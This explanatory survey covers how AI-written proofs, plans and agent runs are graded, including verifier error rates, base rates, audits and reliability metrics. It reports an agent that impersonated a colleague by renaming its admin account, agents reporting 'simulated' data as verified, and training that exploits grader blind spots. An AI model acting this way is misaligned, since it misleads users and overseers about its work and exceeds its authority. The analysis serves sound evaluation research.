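Formal libraries don't yet contain every concept that research mathematics needs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) proposes a format between prose and Lean. It argues that Lean proofs are easy to check because each step has one precise meaning, and because each lemma states its assumptions and conclusion and so can be checked separately. The format aims to keep both properties in ordinary language.

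A model first rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. Another call to the model checks one module at a time, assuming that the modules that module relies on are correct. A final call decides which of the reported errors are serious enough to reject the proof. If every module is short, each check covers about the same amount of text however long the proof is.

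One example is an AI-written solution to an olympiad problem. An early result shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the early result as stronger than it was. The pseudo-formal version puts the early result's exact wording next to the argument that misuses it, and the checker caught the error.

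Barkallah and colleagues compared the pseudo-formal method with asking the same model to check the original proof directly. They ran each method eight times on 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems. Both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the pseudo-formal method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. In strict grading, the verdict on the whole proof matters most. There, the pseudo-formal method caught more of the flawed proofs, but the proofs it rejected weren't consistently more likely to be flawed than those rejected by direct checking.

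Research mathematics was harder. In 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs, though the pseudo-formal method missed fewer. Barkallah and colleagues also tested both methods on 16 proofs from the second *First Proof* batch, in which the referees had identified 24 errors. With a stronger model and a single run, the pseudo-formal method found 66% of them and direct checking found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of the errors each method reported were real.

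Unlike a Lean proof, a pseudo-formal proof is not guaranteed to be correct, because a model still judges every module and the translation may not be faithful. If the translating model repairs a false lemma, the checker will approve a different proof from the one submitted. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the translation with the original and correct any differences, and accuracy fell when they left out this step. They also suggest training models to write in the pseudo-formal format from the start, which would remove the need for translation.

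## Measuring and reducing the grader's own errors

Outside Lean, a person or a model grades the proof, and both make mistakes. Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of how much those mistakes matter. If 5% of submitted proofs are valid, a grader that rejects everything is 95% accurate but never accepts a valid proof.

Anyone who wants to use an accepted proof needs to know how likely it is to be valid. That depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the true negative rate (TNR) and the *base rate* p, the share of submitted proofs that are valid:

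$$P(\text{valid}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, accepts 78.9% of valid proofs and rejects 73.3% of invalid ones. Given 500 valid and 500 invalid proofs, it would accept about 395 of the valid ones and 134 of the invalid ones, so 75% of the accepted proofs would be valid. Given 50 valid and 950 invalid proofs, it would accept about 39 of the valid ones and 254 of the invalid ones, so only 13.5% of the accepted proofs would be valid.

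| Base rate | GPT-5.5's accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything | Valid among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 76% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| 5% | 74% | 95% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 73% | 99% | 3% |

When a grader accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is valid are multiplied by the grader's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, or TPR/(1 − TNR). This ratio is about 3 for GPT-5.5. Raising the probability that a proof is valid from 5% to 95% takes a ratio of 361. To reach that, a grader with GPT-5.5's true positive rate could accept only about one in every 460 invalid proofs.

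Correct answers are normally rare on hard problems. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) gave models 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science and accepted a proof if at least two of three verifier votes approved it. In a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had 23 proofs accepted (5.8%), and Claude Opus 4.8 had between one and three. If the vote wrongly accepted 2% of invalid proofs, about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's 23 successes would be false. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a screening of 700 open conjectures from a database of Erdős problems. Models and then experts found that 13 had been addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature.

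The same arithmetic gives the cost of expert review. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, count how many accepted proofs an expert must read for each valid one:

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p\cdot\text{TPR}}$$

If 5% of the proofs are valid, screening them with GPT-5.5 would reduce the average number an expert must read to find a valid one from 20 to 7.4, but 21% of the valid proofs would never reach the expert.

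Training is more forgiving if the grader's errors are random. At GPT-5.5's error rates, a valid proof earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.79 and an invalid one with probability 0.27. Valid proofs earn more on average at any base rate, so training still favors them even when most of the rewarded proofs are invalid. Errors that the model can learn to provoke are much more dangerous.

### What VerifierBench found

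GPT-5.5's rates come from VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs that Kong and colleagues published in July 2026. They kept proofs on which repeated checks by a smaller model disagreed, so the set is harder than a random sample. Experts read each proof to the end and marked its recoverable errors and its first fatal one. If they had stopped at the first error of any kind, they would often have recorded a trivial slip and missed the flaw that invalidated the proof.

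Each tested model had to give a verdict and the reasons for it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared those reasons with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to each model's first two rates.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Valid among accepted, at a 5% base rate |
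| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 12.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 7.6% |

Most of the eleven models were too lenient. GPT-5.5 was among the strictest, but for about a quarter of its correct rejections, it gave reasons that didn't match the experts'. Some of those reasons may be real errors that the experts hadn't listed, but in the other cases the model reached the right verdict by luck.

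GPT-5.5 also confused recoverable errors with fatal ones. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument.

Skill at writing proofs only partly predicts skill at grading them. On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, better proof writers also tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). The correlation was only 0.21 when the grading score gave equal weight to accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones.

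A newer system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), produced a smaller grading error at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, won gold with 30 of 42 points, while its own verifier and a separate jury of models each put the total at about 32. Both gave too much credit on problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues see this as a blind spot shared by model graders. But the excess was only about two points over the two proofs, so the model graders must still have scored them low.

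### Seven acceptances and no valid proofs

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs that all had critical errors, so the base rate of correct proofs was zero. The weaker model GPT-OSS wrote the proofs, 24 for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Its accuracy was 41/48, or 85.4% (Mahdavi and colleagues report 87.2%), even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Supplying a reference solution didn't fix the problem, and neither did a majority vote over five judgments.

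With so few proofs, the false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%, and the range is wider if proofs of the same problem share errors. The proofs also came from methods that generate many attempts and select the best-looking ones, which probably made their errors harder to spot. As with weak tests, more attempts lead to more false acceptances. A grader that independently accepts each flawed proof with probability 14.6% will accept at least one of sixteen flawed proofs 92% of the time.

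The same paper shows how a low base rate of correct proofs affects grading by a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a set of olympiad proofs, few of which were correct, the model with a standard grading prompt accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

### Rejecting a proof if any check fails

A flawed proof often gets past most checks, so a grader can run several and reject the proof if *any* of them finds a fatal error. If each check catches a flawed proof with probability d and passes a sound one with probability t, and the checks are independent, then k checks give

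$$P(\text{flaw missed})=(1-d)^k\qquad P(\text{sound proof passed})=t^k$$

The table uses d = 40% and t = 97%.

| Checks | Flawed proofs missed | Sound proofs passed | Valid among accepted, at a 5% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 97% | 8% |
| 4 | 13% | 89% | 26% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 78% | 71% |
| 16 | 0.03% | 61% | 99% |

A majority vote would make this grader worse, because each check passes flawed proofs more often than it rejects them, and voting amplifies the more common verdict. A single check catches 40% of flawed proofs, but a vote that requires at least five of the eight checks to reject a proof catches only 17%.

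Rejecting 22% of valid proofs does little harm in training. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that a group of sixteen proofs contains an accepted valid one falls from 56% with a perfect grader to 47% with eight checks. The loss may matter much more to an expert searching for a rare discovery.

### Shared blind spots

The table assumes that each check has the same independent chance of catching any flaw. Suppose instead that 10% of flawed proofs contain an error that no check can detect, while each check catches 44.4% of the rest, which keeps the average at 40%. Eight checks then miss 10.8% of flawed proofs instead of 1.7%. At a base rate of 5%, the share of accepted proofs that are valid falls from 71% to 28%, and more checks cannot bring the missed share below 10%.

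Real checks are far from independent. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and tested it on 94 proofs, comparing a single check of each proof with eight checks, all of which had to pass for the proof to be accepted.

| Rate | One pass | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid proofs accepted | 23.0% | Under 0.001% | 15.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

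Because the verifier's runs were not independent, repeating them was much less effective at catching errors, but it also rejected far fewer valid proofs than independent runs would have. The verifier seems to have made largely the same mistakes each time.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

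$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For these three judges, it gives 1.4. This number measures how much an average of their votes varies, so it can't predict how often all three will miss the same flaw.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Neither experiment used proofs, and some of Kohli's items were ambiguous even to people, but the results are still good reasons not to assume that a unanimously approved answer is almost certainly correct.

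### Splitting the proof and varying the checks

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the any-failure rule, which they call pessimistic verification, on human-graded olympiad proofs. They counted only proofs with full marks as correct. Taking more samples steadily improved the results with pessimistic verification but hardly changed them with majority voting.

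Repeating the same check on the whole proof is wasteful, so they also tried a progressive version. A model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full text for context. The process stops at the first fatal error, so obviously bad proofs take little compute. The table shows results for GPT-5-mini. *Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates.

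| Method | Balanced F1 | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 0.78 | 1 |
| Twelve checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | 12 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 0.85 | 2.4 |

On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the progressive method raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. If 5% of the proofs being graded were valid, the method would raise the share of accepted proofs that are valid from 12% to only 20%.

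Splitting a proof into too many separate checks can make grading less accurate. Mahdavi and colleagues had a model check every step separately and accepted a proof only if all steps passed. The accepted proofs were more often correct, but the method rejected so many correct ones that overall accuracy fell. The progressive method may have avoided this because it makes at most seven checks, so it has fewer chances to reject a correct proof.

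Changing the grader's prompt can uncover errors that rerunning the same prompt misses. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, noticed that models often repeat a proof's flawed reasoning or fill in a missing argument without saying so. One of their prompts uses the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was substantial. With twelve such prompts together, GPT-OSS-120B found the known error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt. The researchers searched for prompts using those same 140 proofs, so the result on new ones would probably be lower.

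Some prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, which makes the any-failure rule impractical. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of twelve checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. This raised the average of the two rates for Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one benchmark.

Another way to protect sound proofs is to check the criticisms, as OSVerify does in its second stage. In the earlier example with eight checks, adding a second stage that confirms 90% of real fatal errors and rejects 90% of false alarms would raise the share of sound proofs that pass from 78% to 98%. The share of flawed proofs that the grader misses would also rise, from 1.7% to 2.8%. These figures assume that all grading mistakes are independent.

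Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b on competition problems (Putnam100) and research problems (FirstProof-Eval). The table shows the share of invalid solutions the grader rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. The last column assumes that the grader rejects exactly 5% of valid solutions and that the base rate is also 5%.

| Method | Putnam100 | FirstProof-Eval | Research solutions an expert reads per valid one |
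| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting | 38.4% | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a trained second stage | 89.6% | 62.3% | 8.5 |

Nie and colleagues set the cut-offs using the benchmarks' own labels. A developer who has to choose a cut-off in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

Formal checking shifts a grader's errors toward rejecting correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates prose proofs into Lean. In user studies, the system rarely accepted a flawed or incomplete proof, but it rejected 15 of 56 correct ones. That is a good tradeoff when valid proofs are rare. If only 5% of proofs were valid and such a system accepted 1% of the flawed ones, 79% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

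### Errors in the human labels

All these rates depend on the human labels being correct. To check the labels, Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that people had marked correct but the progressive method had rejected.

| Grader | Real critical error | Minor error | No real error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

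For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false rejections were justified, because the annotators had missed a critical error. If half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections were justified, as in this sample, its true positive rate would be about 92% instead of 85%. Almost all of the weakest model's apparent false rejections were real grading errors, so a grader's strictness isn't always justified.

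The review covered only one kind of disagreement, and that limit favors the graders. A flawed proof that both the annotators and the model accepted still counts as a success for the model. Finding such proofs would require a new review of the accepted ones.

Label errors also limit how well a benchmark can distinguish strong graders. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of graded proofs, are 90.4% accurate. GPT-OSS-120B already agrees with 87.7% of them. A better grader could score lower by disagreeing with incorrect labels.

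A grader can also score well without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that marks a proof correct only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a line of three hyphens. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens.

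Training a grader on such labels may teach it similar cues. Among the olympiad proofs that Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted, the share that were correct rose from 23% to 54% after reinforcement learning on the corpus. On a separate set with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers to each problem, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, within the normal variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had mostly learned to notice missing justifications and other matters of style.

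### Auditing a grader

An auditor can measure a grader's accuracy by planting errors in sound proofs. The auditor makes two altered copies of each proof, one with a recoverable slip and one with a fatal error, such as a false lemma, a dropped assumption or a missing case. The grader should accept the original and the copy with the slip, reject the copy with the fatal error, and identify that error. Because the three versions are otherwise the same, the grader can't use length, topic or layout to tell them apart.

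Ospanov and colleagues also automated the planting of errors. A model inserts errors meant to lower the mark by a chosen number of points, then critiques and revises the proof until it passes the model's own critique several rounds in a row. When experts marked 50 of these proofs, the intended mark matched theirs exactly for 67% and was within one point for 83%. Experts therefore need to check the planted errors before anyone uses them to judge a grader.

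Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make naturally, so the audit needs real failures from the model whose work the grader will judge. It can also use the errors Barkallah and colleagues collected, which mathematicians made in their own papers and later corrected. Their automated scoring counts an error as found if the grader points to a place inside the corrected theorem or its proof. That could reward a mistaken complaint about the right theorem, so an auditor should also compare the grader's reason with the actual error.

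At least two experts should label each natural proof without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's labels. The second *First Proof* batch came close to this standard. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), thirty referees reviewed its 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees for each. A model can help find suspicious cases, but people have to confirm them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that models asked to spot faulty Lean statements caught most of them but raised many false alarms.

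The audit should report separate error rates for sound proofs, proofs with recoverable slips and each type of fatal error. For 95% of accepted proofs to be valid if only 5% of submitted proofs were valid, GPT-5.5 would have to accept no more than about 0.22% of invalid ones. To show that with 95% confidence, it would have to reject every one of about 1,370 independent invalid proofs. Many proofs of the same few problems would not be enough, because they tend to share errors.

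Once the rates are known, the share a of proofs that the grader accepts gives an estimate of the base rate:

$$p=\frac{a-(1-\text{TNR})}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

If GPT-5.5 accepted 30% of a model's proofs, about 6% of all the proofs would be valid. But if its true negative rate on those proofs were 70% instead of 73.3%, the same acceptance rate would mean that none of them were valid. When valid proofs are rare, having experts read a random sample of the accepted ones is safer than relying on this estimate.

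An audit of a grader, like an audit of a test suite, soon goes out of date once training starts. A grader might catch 90% of ordinary flawed proofs but miss every proof that uses one particular trick. If 1% of flawed proofs use the trick, the true negative rate is 89%. If training raises that share to 30%, the rate falls to 63%, although the grader hasn't changed.

Developers should therefore regularly draw new proofs from the model and have experts label random samples of the accepted and rejected ones. If false acceptances have become more common, the developer can use some of the new proofs to retrain the grader. The next audit needs different proofs, since the retrained grader may simply have learned to recognize the old ones.

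## Grading plans and agent runs

A grader judges a written plan before anyone acts on it, based on whether it would work, and an agent's run afterwards, based on the final state and the actions the agent took to reach it.

### When a plan is valid

Formal planning has an exact definition of a valid plan. Every action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, which change the state of the world. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give the example of a truck delivering a package from Paris to London. If the plan omits loading the package, the truck cannot unload it in London. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) accepts a plan only if it can parse every action, each action's preconditions hold when that action is reached, and the goal holds at the end.

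The share of valid actions means little for a plan that contains an impossible action, because the state after that action is undefined and later actions can't be tested. A grader can report how many actions came before the first impossible one, but the plan still fails.

Models have become good at this kind of planning. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks and checked every plan with a validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. It still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, only about 18% of plans that long would be valid.

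A travel plan also has to meet overall constraints, such as a budget. In the island trip from the first section, the flight lands ten minutes after the day's only ferry leaves. Suppose the traveller can spend €600. Flights cost €180, the ferry €40, two hotel nights €240, the museum €25 and meals €90, which makes €575. An earlier flight would arrive in time for the ferry but costs €40 more, which brings the total to €615 and puts the plan over budget.

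| Requirement | Original plan | Earlier flight | Earlier flight, cheaper room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights run on the chosen dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traveller catches the ferry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hotel has a room on both nights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hotel is near a beach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Museum is open at the planned time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restaurants serve vegetarian food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
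| Traveller is home by Sunday evening | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total is at most €600 | Yes (€575) | No (€615) | Yes (€595) |
| **Share of constraints met** | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| **All constraints met** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If fixing the ferry problem in a travel plan puts it over budget, the repair needs a second change to bring the cost back down. Grading by the share of constraints met gives the same score to a plan that strands the traveller at the port and one that costs €15 too much. If the traveller would happily pay the extra €15, the budget was a preference, and the grader should score it separately from the requirements.

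### Constraints met and plans that work

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, reported both kinds of score for 1,180 travel requests. Each plan had to satisfy eight commonsense constraints, such as not using two conflicting means of transport, and the constraints in the request itself, such as a budget or a type of room. The *micro* pass rate is the share of all constraints met, pooled over all plans. The *macro* pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of one kind. These are the results for GPT-4-Turbo on 1,000 test requests when it received all the information it needed:

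| Measure | Commonsense constraints | Constraints in the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints met (micro) | 80.6% | 44.3% |
| Plans that meet all of them (macro) | 15.2% | 23.1% |

Only 4.4% of the plans met every constraint of both kinds, and that fell to 0.6% when the model had to search for the information itself. A simple program that minimized cost met 72.0% of the commonsense constraints but produced no valid plans.

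Much of the gap comes from compounding pass rates across constraints. Multiplying the rates for the eight commonsense constraints gives about 12%, close to the observed 15.2%. Most of the drop comes from the accommodation's minimum-stay requirement, which only about a third of the plans met.

Adding constraints can lower the success rate more than multiplying the pass rates for each constraint would predict. In *WorldTravel* (2026), the average share of workable plans fell from 36.3% for tasks with 6 or 7 constraints to 3.4% for tasks with 10 or 11. If the constraints were independent and equally hard, the second figure would be about 19%. The fall may be steeper because some constraints interfere with one another, like the ferry and the budget, but tasks with more constraints may also be harder in other ways.

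Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the two scores can still disagree about which model is better. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask for itineraries timed to the minute. A plan earns an eighth of its commonsense score for each of eight areas with no errors, and its personal score is 1 if it meets every request from the user and 0 otherwise. The *composite* score is the average of the two. A plan that adds up its costs wrongly but is otherwise perfect therefore gets (7/8 + 1)/2, or 0.94, although it counts as a failure in the share of fully correct plans. The March 2026 leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page includes these results:

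| Model | Composite score | Fully correct travel plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-high | 85.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, without thinking | 81.6% | 26.3% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest composite score, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working plan far more often. Both this benchmark and TravelPlanner use a language model to convert the written itinerary into structured data before code checks it, so a conversion error can cause a good plan to fail.

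### Checking the final state and the actions

An agent can take a wrong step and still succeed. If it searches for flights on the wrong date and finds none, it can notice the mistake and search again, and nothing outside the run has changed. As the recovery model showed, even a modest chance of repair greatly improves the odds of completing a long task. A grader that failed every run with a wrong step would reject many runs that succeeded.

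The grader should therefore start with the final state. The customer service benchmark τ-bench compares the database after the run with the one the task calls for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for reliability testing partly because this comparison requires no subjective judgment.

The comparison has to include records that should have stayed the same. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) describes Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. A run passes only if every check passes, and the checks cover missing, wrong and extra changes. For example, an agent that files an insurance claim must not alter the customer's coverage. Any sequence of actions that produces the right state can pass. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the records, so a polite closing message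 or a series of successful tool calls doesn't show that the agent finished the task.

But the final state can hide what happened on the way. Suppose an agent charges a customer twice, notices, and refunds one charge. The balance ends up correct, though the customer's rent payment may have bounced in the meantime. Some effects can't be undone at all, so the grader also needs gates that read the log of actions:

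$$V=F\times\prod_j g_j$$

Here F is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise, and $g_j$ is 1 if the run never broke rule j.

| Action | What a later repair can't undo | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | Fees, or a period without the money | The user approved this amount and payee beforehand, and the agent paid once |
| Message | The recipient may already have read it | Every recipient was allowed to see the contents |
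| Deletion | Data without another copy | A tested backup existed before the deletion |
| Change of access rights | Someone may have used the access | The task authorized this change to this account |

The order of events matters in all four rows. An agent that pays first and asks for approval afterwards leaves the same final state as one that asks first. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that retries a request writes it anew, so a filter that looks for copies of the first request may miss the second. A gate on double payments should therefore count the payments that went through. Each gate should rest on something software can read directly from the log, because a gate's mistakes are so serious.

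### Stopping and asking for help

Sometimes an agent should leave a task unfinished, for example because the user left out a date, a payment needs a manager's approval, or no itinerary fits the budget. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task, completing it within the rules, and *safe termination*, which means stopping or handing the task to a person where the task allows it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It completes 60 within the rules, completes 5 by breaking a rule, stops for a good reason in 15 and fails in 20. A success rate of 60% counts the justified stops as failures. Leaving them out of the total gives 60/85, or 71%. But if the developer also left out stops without a good reason, an agent could raise its score by giving up on difficult tasks. It is better to report all four numbers and count an unjustified stop as a failure. To tell the two kinds of stop apart, the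 grader has to check the stated reason against the facts, for example by confirming that a required approval was missing.

At each of 570 turns in a conversation with a traveller, the agent in *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) must give an itinerary, ask for clarification or report that no solution exists. *Trip+* grades this choice first. If the agent chooses the wrong kind of response, its itinerary gets no quality score.

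| Model | Right kind of response | Requests fulfilled | Average quality of scored plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90% | 75% | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 34% | 20% | 0.639 |

The models look equally good in the last column because it covers only the plans that passed the first check. Any quality score that covers only runs that passed an earlier check should appear next to the share of runs that passed.

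### Evidence that agents ignore

An agent can repair only the errors it notices. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. Anthropic's language model Claude did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run from start to finish.

In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

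Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or a tool flagged one in 29 runs, and the agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

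The main example comes from a separate collection. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. It never copied the code or restored the account's name. Even if someone had replied and the server had started, a grader should have failed the run, because the task did not authorize the agent to change the user directory. A grader who checked only the code and the server would have missed that change.

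The study can't show how often agents recover from errors, because it includes only failed runs and an agent that fixed its error would usually have succeeded. No people repeated the annotation to test its reliability. However, people had earlier marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark in 59% of them. None of the 95 runs affected an outside system, so the study provides no evidence about payments or messages.

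A plain text search, which doesn't depend on Claude, showed that a content filter crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs by one system. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A grader should record such crashes separately, or developers will look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Succeeding every time

A business that uses an agent for refunds needs it to work every time. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight runs succeeds, is almost 100%.

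To estimate pass^k, evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes, and average this over all tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The pass^k estimate can be misleading for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials, calculates a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. The formula gives 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and zero for fewer. An agent with a true rate of 80% gets these counts 11%, 27%, 30% and 32% of the time, so its average estimate equals the true chance of 17%. The estimate is therefore right on average over many tasks, but very noisy for one task unless the number of trials, n, is much larger than k.

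Li and colleagues ran every Thinkingbox-Bench task 20 times with 18 models, three of which appear here.

| Model | Pass@1 | At least one success in 20 | 20 successes in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points on a single run and by 30 points when all twenty runs must succeed. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of completing every task, it would almost never complete one twenty times in a row. It completed nearly half of the tasks every time, so its failures must be concentrated in the remaining tasks.

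Pass^k therefore measures only the chance of succeeding every time when the same request comes in k times. If eight customers each bring a different task, chosen at random, the chance that Claude Opus 5 satisfies all of them is 0.665⁸, or about 4%, whereas its pass^8 must be at least 47.5%. A single average also hides changes in performance on individual tasks, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs of the same task.

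### Credit for milestones

When an agent fails a long task, the final verdict doesn't show how far it got. *The Horizon Gap* finds that researchers respond to this in both training and evaluation by adding signals for individual steps. One is *milestone credit*, which gives points for intermediate results. For a refund, the milestones might be finding the order, checking that it qualifies, getting the customer's confirmation and issuing the refund. An agent that stops after the third gets 75% of the points, even though it hasn't issued the refund.

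In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 66.8% but passed only 28.7% of the tasks in full. If a full pass scores 100%, its failed runs averaged about 53%. Mean scores can make a large difference between models look small. On hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was more than twice that of Claude Sonnet 5 (18.6% against 7.9%), while its mean score was only about 28% higher (58.2% against 45.3%).

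Scores on individual criteria can still show why a run failed. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) discusses CoreCraft, a simulated company in which the best model met every criterion on 30.8% of tasks. Some agents looked only for "fulfilled" orders when the task also asked for paid and pending ones. Others searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the system stored the name as "VortexLabs", and gave up. Both kinds of run score zero, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

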